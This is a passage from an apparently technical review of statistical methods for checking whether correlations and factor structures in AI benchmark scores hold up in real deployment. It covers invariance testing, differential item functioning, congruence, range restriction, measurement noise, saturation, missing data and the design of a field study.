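When models B and D swap all their scores, no loading or intercept changes, so even scalar invariance holds. Invariance describes the tasks and doesn't guarantee that each model keeps its rank. To check ranks too, the analyst can fit both conditions together, with eight columns (four tasks in each condition) and one factor per condition. Each task's two errors should be free to correlate, since a model with an unusual weakness on a task will probably have it in both conditions. The correlation between the two factors then shows how well the models kept their order, and it is 0.6 when B and D swap scores.

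Standardising each column of benchmark scores separately in each condition would spoil an invariance test, because it would remove differences between the intercepts and put the loadings in different units. Metric invariance doesn't guarantee that the raw scores correlate equally in both conditions. If results are noisier in deployment, the correlations between tasks fall even though the loadings stay the same. Strict invariance, a further level, requires equal error variances. Jorgensen (2017), in *Applying Permutation Tests and Multivariate Modification Indices to Configurally Invariant Models*, notes that researchers test it less often because comparisons of factors don't depend on it.

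### Comparing looser and stricter versions

Estimated loadings are never exactly equal, so the analyst has to decide whether the differences matter. The usual method is to fit the equations three times. The first version requires only the grouping to be the same in both conditions. The second also requires equal loadings, and the third adds equal intercepts. Each version is a special case of the one before, or *nested* in it, so it can never fit better. The analyst therefore looks at how much worse it fits.

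The traditional measure of fit is the chi-square statistic, which grows with the gap between the observed covariances and those the fitted model implies. With four tasks and one factor, requiring equal loadings across the two conditions adds three restrictions, because one of the four loadings only sets the factor's unit. If the loadings really are equal, these restrictions raise chi-square by more than 7.8 only about 5% of the time.

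*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) works through an example with about 2,000 employees in Brazil and New Zealand. The employees answered seven questions about helping their colleagues and five about suggesting improvements at work. Forcing the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 16.2 for ten restrictions, which chance could explain (p = 0.09). Forcing the intercepts to be equal raised it by another 137, far more than chance could explain.

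Scalar invariance therefore fails the chi-square test. But chi-square also grows with the sample size, so with enough data the test will reject invariance over trivial differences. Most researchers therefore also look at changes in the fit indices. The CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 at each step. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* also allows the RMSEA to change by up to 0.015. For the SRMR, a measure of the typical gap between observed and implied correlations, its limit is 0.030 at the metric step and 0.010 at the scalar step. In the employee data, the CFI fell by 0.009 at the scalar step, so scalar invariance narrowly meets the CFI criterion despite failing the chi-square test.

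Fischer and Karl report that there is no general agreement on these limits, and that some simulations support a looser limit of 0.02 for the CFI at the metric step when there are more than ten groups. They also note that the indices can penalise a structure for having high loadings, even though high loadings mean more reliable measurement. Benchmarks tend to have very high loadings, so limits worked out for questionnaires may not suit them.

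### Partial invariance and anchor tasks

Often only a few tasks behave differently in the two conditions. The analyst can let those tasks have separate loadings or intercepts and keep the others equal, which gives *partial invariance*. In the employee data, Fischer and Karl freed the loading of one question about helping. They looked for candidates using modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would drop if one restriction were lifted.

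The tasks that stay equal are called *anchor items*. They put the two conditions on one scale, so a bad choice of anchor distorts the results for every other task. In the scenario where A and D exchange coding scores, the loading of mathematics stays at 15 and the loading of coding falls from 12 to about 2. Software commonly sets the factor's unit by fixing one loading at 1. If the mathematics loading is fixed, coding falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Fixing the coding loading instead, with the same data, makes coding seem stable and mathematics seem to jump from 1.25 to about 7, even though only coding's loading changed.

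With four tasks the mistake is easy to spot, because mathematics, science questions and long documents would all seem to jump by the same factor, and it is far more plausible that one task changed than that three did. But if half of the tasks had changed together, the analyst could not tell from the scores alone which half to trust. The analyst would need some other reason to believe that certain tasks work the same way in both conditions, for example that they ran with the same prompts, tools and scoring.

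Falling back on partial invariance can also fail. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists with 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions. Metric invariance held but scalar invariance did not, and the software could not find a solution for partial invariance. They then used *alignment*, a method that doesn't require any parameter to be exactly equal across groups and looks for a solution with a few large differences and many negligible ones. It gave acceptable solutions for only two of the survey's four factors.

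The ranking of countries by these aligned scores correlated at 0.97 with the original ranking, yet 62 of the 68 countries changed position, one of them by 15 places. Most of this movement came from dropping two of the original ranking's four factors, not from correcting for a lack of invariance. When Yang and Ma dropped the two factors without aligning the scores, 62 countries also changed position. Alignment itself moved 36 countries, typically by one place.

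Yang and Ma also describe a dispute over whether invariance is necessary. Some researchers argue that comparisons can be valid without it and that the worry is overblown. Others reply that a failure of invariance can affect averages, rankings and correlations in ways that are hard to tell apart from real differences between groups. For AI systems, whether invariance is needed depends on the purpose. Inferring an untested ability from a tested one requires the loadings to stay the same across conditions, but someone who only wants to know which model will do best in a given product can compare results in that product directly.

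### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem at the level of a single question or task. A task shows DIF if two models of equal ability have different chances of solving it because one attempts it in the test and the other in deployment. The comparison has to match models on ability, since a gap in raw success rates might only mean that the models in one condition were better.

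A common way to detect DIF is to fit three nested regressions for each task:

1. log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × ability
2. log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × condition
3. log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × condition + β₃ × ability × condition

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and "condition" is 0 for the test and 1 for use. If the second regression fits clearly better than the first, the task is easier or harder in use for all models equally, which is *uniform* DIF. If the third fits clearly better than the second, the difference depends on a model's ability, which is *non-uniform* DIF.

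In item response theory, an example of uniform DIF is a task with a discrimination of 1 whose difficulty is 0 in the test and 1 in use. A model with an ability of 0 drops from a 50% chance of success in the test to 27% in use, and a model with an ability of 2 drops from 88% to 73% but stays ahead. An example of non-uniform DIF is a task whose difficulty stays at 0 but whose discrimination falls from 2 in the test to 0.5 in use. A model with an ability of 1 then drops from 88% to 62%, while a model with an ability of −1 rises from 12% to 38%, so the task separates the two much less. Uniform DIF corresponds to a changed intercept and non-uniform DIF to a changed loading, so non-uniform DIF is more worrying for anyone who relies on correlations between tasks.

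The weak point is the measure of ability, because analysts usually estimate it from the same set of tasks, some of which may have DIF. The software that Fischer and Karl recommend handles this by *purification*. It flags the tasks that seem to have DIF, then re-estimates ability, using the unflagged tasks as anchors and giving the flagged ones separate values for each group. It repeats these steps until the results settle. This still requires enough tasks without DIF.

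The result also depends on the threshold. In the employee data, a significance test flagged one of the seven questions about helping, but a rule based on the variance explained flagged none. Published cutoffs for variance explained differ widely. Fischer and Karl cite a convention that treats anything below 0.13 as negligible, whereas *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* counts 0.02 as meaningful.

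*The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* points out that regressions of this kind need no full factor model. This makes them fairly easy to apply to the question-level records that benchmarks produce, and researchers have already used DIF to compare families of language models. In simulations in *Scale length does matter* (D’Urso, De Roover and colleagues, 2021), factor-analytic methods were better than item response theory at detecting that a scale as a whole had changed, but neither approach was always better for single items.

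### Congruence and principal angles

Analysts sometimes have only two tables of loadings, or too few models for a nested comparison. They can then describe how similar the loadings are. The most common measure is *Tucker's congruence coefficient*. For loadings a₁, a₂, … in one condition and b₁, b₂, … in the other,

**φ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √[(a₁² + a₂² + …) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)]**

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings, with each list pictured as an arrow in a space that has one axis per task. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values above 0.95 indicate that the factors are equal. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes such cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb, with proposals ranging from 0.80 to 0.95. Formal significance tests help little because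 they can give a significant result even for factors known to differ.

With several factors, the analyst first has to remove differences that come only from rotation. *Procrustes rotation* does this by turning one table of loadings as a rigid whole until it is as close as possible to the other. After this step, the two factors in the employee data had congruences of 0.97 and 0.98 between Brazil and New Zealand, although the ordinary correlations between the same loadings were only 0.81 and 0.89. Fischer and Karl conclude that the method can support configural invariance but not metric invariance, because single items may differ considerably while the overall figure stays high.

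*Principal angles* compare two conditions without matching individual factors. Two factors span a plane in the space of tasks, and rotating them moves the axes within the plane without changing the plane. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one condition's plane and any direction in the other's. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Maimon and colleagues take 25 degrees or less as a sign of strong similarity. When they fitted six or seven factors instead of eight, the angles were between 43 and 60 degrees. The largest angle matters as well as the smallest, because one general factor common to both conditions can keep the smallest near zero even when the group factors point in very different directions.

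Both measures also depend on the choice of method. Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with principal components from the same score matrix and found congruences between 0.29 and 0.93, even though the AI models were the same in both analyses.

### How a high congruence can hide a broken grouping

Suppose that four tasks have standardised loadings of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80 on one factor in the test, and 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 in use. Multiplying the pairs and adding them up gives 0.81 + 0.68 + 0.32 + 0.16 = 1.97. The squared loadings add up to 2.8125 in the test and 1.65 in use, so

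**φ = 1.97 / √(2.8125 × 1.65) ≈ 0.91**

By convention, this counts as fair similarity. The angle between the two lists is about 24 degrees, which also passes the 25-degree rule. Even the ordinary correlation between the loadings, which Fischer and Karl call the most stringent index, is 0.92.

The correlations between the tasks look very different. With one factor, each is the product of two loadings.

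| Pair of tasks | Correlation in the test | Correlation in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Scores on task 3 account for 41% of the variance in task 4 scores in the test, but less than 1% in use. In use, tasks 1 and 2 still group together, task 3 is only weakly related to them, and task 4 is almost unrelated to the other three. A narrower range of ability among the models in use could not explain this, because it would have lowered all four loadings, and task 1's loading has not changed.

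The coefficient stays high because tasks 1 and 2 contribute 1.49 of the 1.97 in the numerator. It also doesn't depend on the overall size of the loadings. If all four loadings had halved, the coefficient would be exactly 1, even though every correlation between tasks would have fallen to a quarter of its value.

General factors make the problem worse. When every loading is positive, the two arrows can't point in very different directions. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, all ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76 on the general factor. Any two lists of loadings between 0.76 and 1 have a congruence of at least 0.96. Two such structures would therefore count as equal by the usual rule, even if the benchmark with the highest loading in one had the lowest in the other.

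A congruence coefficient is still a reasonable first check, since a low value is a clear warning, but a high value should always be reported with the loadings and the implied correlations. *Factor Structure and Validity of Composite Scores*, a study of cognitive tests in healthy adults and patients with brain tumours, uses the coefficient as a fallback when no common grouping fits both groups. With enough models, the nested comparison would detect the change in this example at the metric step, and the modification indices would point to tasks 3 and 4.

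### Permutation tests

Any two sets of scores will give slightly different loadings, so an analyst also needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. A *permutation test* estimates this by shuffling the condition labels. If the labels make no difference, the shuffled data should look much like the real data.

A grouping can fit badly because the two groups being compared differ, or because it is wrong in the same way for both. Ordinary fit statistics don't separate these causes, so Jorgensen uses shuffling to do so. His example is a set of nine mental tests, sorted into three factors, that 301 pupils took at two schools. The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.923 and an RMSEA of 0.097, which would usually count against configural invariance. He then reassigned the pupils to the schools at random many times and refitted the three factors each time. Between 17% and 19% of the shuffled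 data sets fitted at least as badly as the real one, depending on the index. This gave no sign that the schools differed, so the sensible repair was to change the grouping for both. The distinction matters for benchmarks because even the structure that Hardy and colleagues prefer has a CFI below the usual cutoff.

Jorgensen's pupils each belonged to one school or the other, but AI models can appear in both conditions. When they do, the shuffle must stay within each model. For every model, the analyst tosses a coin, and on heads swaps its whole row of test scores with its whole row of scores from use. Keeping the rows whole preserves the relations between a model's scores. After each round, the analyst recalculates the difference of interest, such as the gap between two correlations or one minus the congruence. The p-value is the share of rounds in which this difference is at least as large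 as in the unshuffled data. Before shuffling, the analyst should subtract each column's average within each condition. Otherwise, a uniform ten-point fall in use would raise the correlations in the shuffled tables, because some rows would be ten points lower than others on every score.

In the invented table, the correlation between mathematics and coding drops by 0.83 when A and D exchange coding scores. Models B, C and E have the same scores in both conditions, so only the coin tosses for A and D matter. The difference is again 0.83 if both rows stay or both move, and 0.17 if only one moves. Half of all rounds therefore match the observed difference, and the p-value is 0.5. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, with five models and about 0.002 with ten. Fischer and Karl recommend more than 200 respondents for invariance tests in general. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving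 LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, gives the small number of models as one reason such methods came late to AI benchmarks.

### When live use produces different outcomes

If a benchmark measures whether patches pass automated tests and the field data record whether developers keep the code, the two loadings belong to different variables. An analyst therefore can't require the loadings to be equal, but can still ask whether both variables depend on the same ability.

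In a *joint factor model*, the score matrix has one row per model and columns for both benchmark scores and field outcomes, for example three mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks, three field outcomes from mathematical work and three from programming. Three columns per factor is the usual minimum. The analyst then compares how well different groupings fit the data. In one, a coding factor covers the coding benchmarks and the programming outcomes, and a mathematics factor covers the rest. In another, all the benchmarks share one factor and all the field outcomes share a second, whatever their subject. If the first grouping fits better, the structure has carried over to live use, but if the second fits better, the correlations depend more on the setting than on the skill.

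The raw correlations give a first hint. If coding benchmarks correlated at 0.7 with programming outcomes and at 0.5 with mathematical ones, and mathematics benchmarks showed the reverse, that would favour a shared structure. If all four correlations were 0.5, the benchmarks would give some information about general ability in use but none about particular skills.

If there is only one field outcome, the analyst can add it as a new column. Maimon and colleagues designed a similar procedure for deciding whether a new benchmark is redundant. They check whether the new column loads above 0.3 on any existing factor, how well the factors reproduce its scores, and whether including it rotates the factors by more than 15 degrees. The same steps would work for a field outcome, but low loadings could mean either that the outcome depends on an ability the benchmarks miss or that its measurement is noisy.

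Testing predictive validity requires less, because the analyst only correlates a benchmark score or factor value with the field outcome and needs no theory of how the outcomes relate to each other. A strong correlation is therefore only weak evidence of a shared structure. Maimon and colleagues also compared each of their factors with the Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure preference more than success at a task. The factors for general language understanding and specialist questions correlated strongly with the ratings, while those for precision and graduate-level reasoning correlated only weakly, though 13 models are too few to be sure of the difference. A single benchmark, in which models answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, correlated with the ratings at about 0.97, so anyone who only wanted to predict the ratings could have used it without the factors.

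## Apparent shifts caused by sampling and measurement error

Even a well-chosen test can suggest that the structure has changed when the models' abilities are related exactly as before. A correlation depends on which models are included and how noisy their scores are, and deployment usually differs from benchmarking in both respects. Companies deploy only some of the models that researchers test, and they often measure outcomes crudely.

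### Range restriction

Suppose that mathematics and coding scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points in a full panel and correlate at 0.80. Each extra point in mathematics then goes with 0.8 extra points in coding on average, and the coding scores scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 12 points. Companies now deploy only the models that did well in mathematics, and among these the standard deviation in mathematics is 10 points. The line and the scatter around it stay the same. But the line now accounts for a standard deviation of 8 points in coding instead of 16, so the scatter matters more and the correlation drops to about 0.55. This effect is called *range restriction*. In general,

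**correlation in the narrower panel = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)**

where ρ is the correlation in the full panel and u is the narrower spread divided by the full one. A halved spread is not an extreme case. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of the models has about half the spread of the whole panel.

Universities have the same problem with entrance examinations because they see later grades only for the applicants they admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it. Selection on a third variable can also weaken a correlation. For example, mathematics and coding scores might correlate at 0.80 with each other and with an overall rating. If companies choose models by that rating and its spread halves, the correlation between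 mathematics and coding falls to 0.62.

Real leaderboards show a similar pattern. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) measured the *effective dimensionality* of several leaderboards. This is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and the number of benchmarks if they are all uncorrelated. In all three leaderboards below, effective dimensionality was higher for the top half of models than for all models.

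| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Top half | Expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| The same, with older benchmarks added | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

The last column is a rough calculation, assuming that all the benchmarks are equally correlated and that scores follow a bell curve. Wang interprets the increases as further dimensions becoming visible among strong models. But selecting strong models would by itself produce increases of about this size, so the figures are poor evidence that abilities are related differently in those models. In a fourth dataset, with 49 models and 31 benchmarks, the figure fell from 7.12 to 5.71 in the top half, possibly because having fewer models than benchmarks lowers the measure.

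The simplest remedy is to recalculate the benchmark correlations using only the deployed models, so that both conditions have the same restricted range. An analyst who wants an estimate for the full panel can apply the formula in reverse. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains that this correction assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter. In the paper's simulations of yes-or-no outcomes such as graduation, treating rejected applicants' outcomes as missing data and filling them in repeatedly gave more accurate results. When selection uses several criteria, researchers can use the full table of variances and covariances, as *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* does for medical students.

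All these corrections require a definition of the full panel. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* argues that the main difficulty in employment research is finding the right reference population, which should be everyone who applied for the job. AI models have no such applicant list, and a leaderboard that accepts any upload contains thousands of minor variants that nobody considered deploying.

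Comparing unstandardised loadings avoids much of the problem. In the example, the slope is 0.8 before and after selection. These loadings stay the same if companies select models on the underlying ability, but shift somewhat if they select on a single benchmark score, because that also favours models that scored well on that benchmark partly by chance.

### Noisy outcomes

Random error lowers correlations too, by an amount that depends on the reliability of both scores:

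**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)**

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and a field outcome has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.80 between them will appear as about 0.54. An outcome such as whether a developer keeps a piece of code could easily be this noisy, since it depends on the developer as well as the model. Benchmark scores also contain error. Federiakin found a reliability of 0.789 for factor scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Stanford AIMS Lab warns that variation between prompts and between human graders is often larger than the differences between models.

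Range restriction makes this worse, because it removes real differences between models and leaves the noise. If the spread of true ability on the benchmark also halves in this example, the benchmark's reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.69 and the outcome's from 0.5 to 0.34. The observed correlation is only 0.27, although the relationship between the two abilities hasn't changed.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula recovers the true one if the reliabilities are right. If an analyst puts the outcome's reliability at 0.4 when it is really 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.89 instead of 0.80. Measuring the outcome more often is safer. Averaging k independent measurements raises a reliability of R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), so four measurements raise 0.5 to 0.8, and nine raise it to 0.9. A joint factor model also separates shared variation from noise, but it needs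 several outcomes per ability and independent errors.

### Old and new models in one panel

Pooling models from different years usually has the opposite effect and inflates the correlations. For example, a sample might contain equal numbers of old models, which average 30 on both mathematics and coding, and new models, which average 70 on both. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between generations contributes 400 to each variance and to the covariance, while differences within generations add 100 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The overall correlation is therefore 400/500, or 0.80. If only the new models are deployed, the correlation in deployment will be zero, and a strong relationship will appear to have disappeared.

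Epoch AI suspects that this explains some of the high correlations for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. Current models do differ from each other on both.

The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics benchmark with MuSR, its multistep reasoning benchmark. The scores correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a set of 188 mostly well-known ones. A researcher who treated the full leaderboard as test results and the well-known models as deployed systems would report a large shift, even though every score came from the same benchmarks.

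Sha and Zhao largely attribute the reversal to model size, since large models beat small ones on both benchmarks. But size can't be the whole explanation, because after they controlled for it, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full leaderboard and about −0.63 in the smaller set. How models got into the smaller set, or how their developers trained them, probably also matters.

A researcher can subtract each generation's average before correlating the scores, or control for model size. When *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) controlled for size, the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and parallel analysis suggested six factors instead of five. But these adjustments also remove real differences in ability, because newer and larger models are usually more capable. Someone choosing between current models needs the correlation within a generation,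 while a forecaster looking several years ahead can also use the correlation pooled across generations.

### Saturated benchmarks

When models' scores cluster near 100%, chance accounts for a larger share of the differences between them. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is about 0.95. When the models average 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. If the standard deviation of their true scores has also fallen to 1.5 points, the reliability is only about 0.5, which weakens every observed correlation with that benchmark.

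Sha and Zhao show how saturation can look like a change in structure. On SWE-bench Verified, effective dimensionality across single tasks fell by 28% as the average share of tasks that coding agents solved rose from 25% to 66%. The trend disappeared when Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 tasks, out of 500, whose variance in results changed by less than 20% between early and late agents. But saturation does not explain every such change. Across the six benchmark scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, effective dimensionality also fell from weak models to fairly strong ones, and it still fell when Sha and Zhao gave every benchmark the same variance.

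Tasks that a model passes about half the time carry the most information about its ability. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore keep a task only if at least one of nine reference models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. They run each model 40 times on each task to distinguish chance failures from tasks that are unusually hard for that model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) divides the spread of the top five models' scores on an old benchmark by the spread of the top five on a newer one, and uses the ratio as a warning sign of saturation. Field outcomes can saturate too. If users accept 98% of a certain kind of answer, the acceptance rate can hardly correlate with anything.

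### Copies counted as independent models

A leaderboard with a hundred rows may contain ten base models and ninety slightly retrained copies of them. The usual formulas for uncertainty treat every row as a separate piece of evidence. For two unrelated scores, a better approximation is

**effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)**

where n is the number of rows, m is the number of models per family, and a and b are the correlations between relatives on the two scores. With a hundred models in families of ten and a resemblance of 0.8 on both, the panel is worth about 15 independent models. For an observed correlation of 0.80, a hundred independent models would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.86, whereas 15 would give one from 0.49 to 0.93.

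The resemblance extends beyond direct copies. *TokenPrint* (2026), which presents a fingerprint for tracing a language model's origins, reports an average similarity of 0.33 between fine-tuned models and their base (from only three pairs), 0.25 between successive generations and 0.17 between unrelated models. Successive generations from one developer are therefore probably not fully independent either.

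Keeping one model per family is the crudest solution and discards data. An analyst can instead resample whole families when estimating uncertainty, or include a family effect in the statistical model. Linguists include family effects because related languages inherit their features together. In *Computational Typology* (2025), a model with family effects fitted the data on two grammatical features far better than one that treated the languages as independent. The analysis showed that the features correlate across families, but could not establish whether they also correlate within them. Benchmark data could easily leave the same question unanswered, because many developers have only a few models.

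### Missing scores

Few models have a score on every benchmark, and the usual ways of filling the gaps distort correlations in opposite directions. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 and half the scores on the second are missing at random. Filling the gaps with that benchmark's average lowers the correlation to 0.57, because the filled-in scores don't vary. Predicting the missing scores from the first benchmark with a regression line raises the correlation to 0.88, because the filled-in scores lie exactly on the line.

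*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, Soft-Impute, which fills in missing scores by reconstructing the score matrix from a few underlying dimensions, restoring the known scores, and repeating. This may predict an individual score well, but a factor analysis of the completed matrix will partly reflect the few dimensions that the method assumed.

Correlating each pair of benchmarks only on the models they share avoids filling gaps with invented scores, but the correlations then come from different sets of models, and those sets can be small. Zhu included only benchmarks with scores for at least sixty models. In that dataset, this meant that every pair shared more than a hundred models and kept the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1.

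Pfaffel and colleagues recommend two other methods. In *multiple imputation*, the analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, analyses each completed table and averages the results. *Full-information maximum likelihood* estimates the correlations directly from whatever scores exist. Both methods assume that the known scores explain which ones are missing. That assumption fails if developers withhold poor results that could not be predicted from the rest of the table.

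Item response models can also work with incomplete data. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that they recovered the true ranking of AI models from sparse tables better than simple averages did. But the paper generated the simulated answers with the same two-parameter model it used for estimation, which is the most favourable case for that method.

### Item response models with few test-takers

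Differential item functioning is especially hard to study with few models, because the analyst must estimate every question's difficulty and discrimination. AI benchmarks often have more questions than models, unlike educational tests, which typically have many more test-takers than questions.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four estimation tools recover known question characteristics and abilities from simulated answers. The simulations used three item response models, with question characteristics and ability distributions taken from six widely used benchmarks. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, classical estimators could become impractical on large benchmarks. Tools that scale to such benchmarks could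 give unreliable rankings and question parameters when the panel of AI systems was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve. Many panels have both problems, for example when a few strong commercial models score far above a cluster of small open ones.

Studies with real models have had the same problem. In *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), standard item response estimates from 50 models and 100 mathematics questions were unusable. One reason is that if almost every model fails a question, its estimated difficulty grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that estimated discrimination does the same when a question perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, because a steeper curve always fits better. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a two-parameter item response model to 15 language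 models, and the software never reached a stable solution. Some ability estimates were as extreme as −15.9, on a scale where values usually lie between about −3 and 3. The paper cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) provides some evidence that small panels can give stable estimates. Its difficulty estimates, based on 12 models, stayed stable when any one model was left out. This is a mild test, since each run keeps 11 of the 12 models, and it concerns only difficulty. Small panels are often large enough to fit a statistical model that gives every question the same discrimination, but such a model rules out in advance the changes in loadings that an analyst of capability structure is looking for.

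### How many models a comparison needs

Comparing two correlations takes far fewer models than estimating thousands of question parameters, but still more than many studies have. To compare correlations r₁ and r₂ from two independent panels, statisticians first transform each into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which makes its uncertainty nearly independent of its size. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

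**models per panel ≈ 3 + 2 × (2.80 / (z₁ − z₂))²**

Fisher's z-transformation converts correlations of 0.80 and 0.50 to 1.10 and 0.55, and telling them apart takes about 55 models per panel. Telling 0.80 from 0.70 takes almost 300 per panel. Measurement error increases the number needed. If every score has a reliability of 0.5, true correlations of 0.80 and 0.50 appear as 0.40 and 0.25, and telling them apart takes about 560 models per panel. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* bases its correlations among three benchmarks on nine shared models. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93.

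Measuring the same models in both conditions can reduce the number of models needed. An unusual model, such as one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at coding, tends to lower both correlations, so part of the sampling error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The size of the reduction depends on how closely results match across conditions, and there is none if results in use are unrelated to test scores. Suppose that each skill's test score correlates at 0.80 with the same skill's result in use and at 0.60 with the other skill's. About 26 models, each measured twice, are then enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.50, instead of two separate panels of 55. Using the same models also prevents differences in range, age and family from being mistaken for a difference between the conditions.

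The analysis must account for the pairing. *cocor*, a free software package for comparing correlations, has separate tests for independent panels and for correlations measured on the same cases. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* criticises the common practice of testing each correlation separately and comparing which ones are significant. One correlation can be significant and the other non-significant, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

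### A study that could settle the question

A direct study would start with a fixed list of model versions, ideally 30 or more from many developers, all available on one platform. Each version would keep the same harness throughout because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, an agent benchmark measures a model together with the software around it. The researchers would choose several types of work, such as coding, data analysis, writing and questions about documents.

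The researchers would then assign incoming requests to models at random, because users might otherwise save their hardest problems for the strongest models and make those models look worse in use than they are. They would also replay a sample of the same requests under controlled conditions, where every model attempts each request and is scored by the same rules as in live use. Together with public benchmark scores, this gives three sets of correlations for the same models. A change between the public benchmarks and the replayed requests would suggest an effect of the tasks or the scoring, while a change between the replayed requests and live use would suggest an effect of the users or the circumstances of use. Because the replayed and live tasks match, the researchers could also compare factor loadings and intercepts between those two settings.

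Measuring the outcomes reliably would take many requests. If models succeed on 60% of requests on average and their true success rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, measuring those rates with a reliability of 0.9 takes about 860 requests per model for each type of work. With 30 models and four types of work, that is roughly 100,000 live requests, and more if the same users send many of them.

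Before seeing any results, the researchers would publish which correlations they will compare and how large a change would matter. They would also commit to how they will handle related models and missing scores, and how they will choose the number of factors. These choices can change the answer, and with a panel of only 30, an analyst who tried enough combinations could probably find a striking result.

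Privacy is a serious obstacle because real requests contain unpublished code, business documents and medical details. Users who agree to share their requests may not be typical, and removing the sensitive parts changes the tasks. Replaying long conversations is also difficult because a user's second message responds to the original model's answer and may make no sense after another model's. A simulated user could reply instead, but this would bring back some of the artificiality the study is meant to avoid.

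A drawback of random assignment is that some users will get a weaker model than they would have chosen. That may be acceptable for drafting an email but hardly for medical advice, so the study might have to leave out the uses where the answer matters most. Developers can also update or withdraw a model before the study ends.

The hardest limit is the number of models. Few platforms offer 30 distinct current models, and many of those come from the same few developers, so the effective sample size is smaller. Adding older models would enlarge the panel but would also mix generations and inflate the correlations in both conditions.

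## Why scores on different benchmarks move together

Until someone runs such a study, expectations about deployment depend on what causes benchmark scores to correlate. There are four common explanations, and more than one may be true.

One possible explanation is that a single underlying ability drives performance on every task. If so, a model that does well on mathematics and coding tests should also do well on work that nobody tested, and most of the correlations should hold in deployment.

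Training data and scale could also make scores rise together, without a shared underlying ability. Larger models trained on more text have seen more examples of mathematics, code and medicine, so all their scores are higher even if the skills are unrelated. If this is the cause, the correlations should hold for work that the training data cover well, such as programming in popular languages, and weaken for work that follows a company's in-house procedures. They should also weaken among models of similar size.

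Developers may also improve many skills at once because customers want all of them. If so, the correlations should hold only among the skills that developers work to improve.

Finally, training may have prepared models for the format of the tests. *AI Cartography* and most other large studies use the Open LLM Leaderboard, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that the leaderboard's questions share features such as multiple-choice scoring. A model that handles this format well scores higher on several benchmarks at once. Users rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so the correlation that comes from this format should disappear when systems are deployed.

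### A general factor without a single cause

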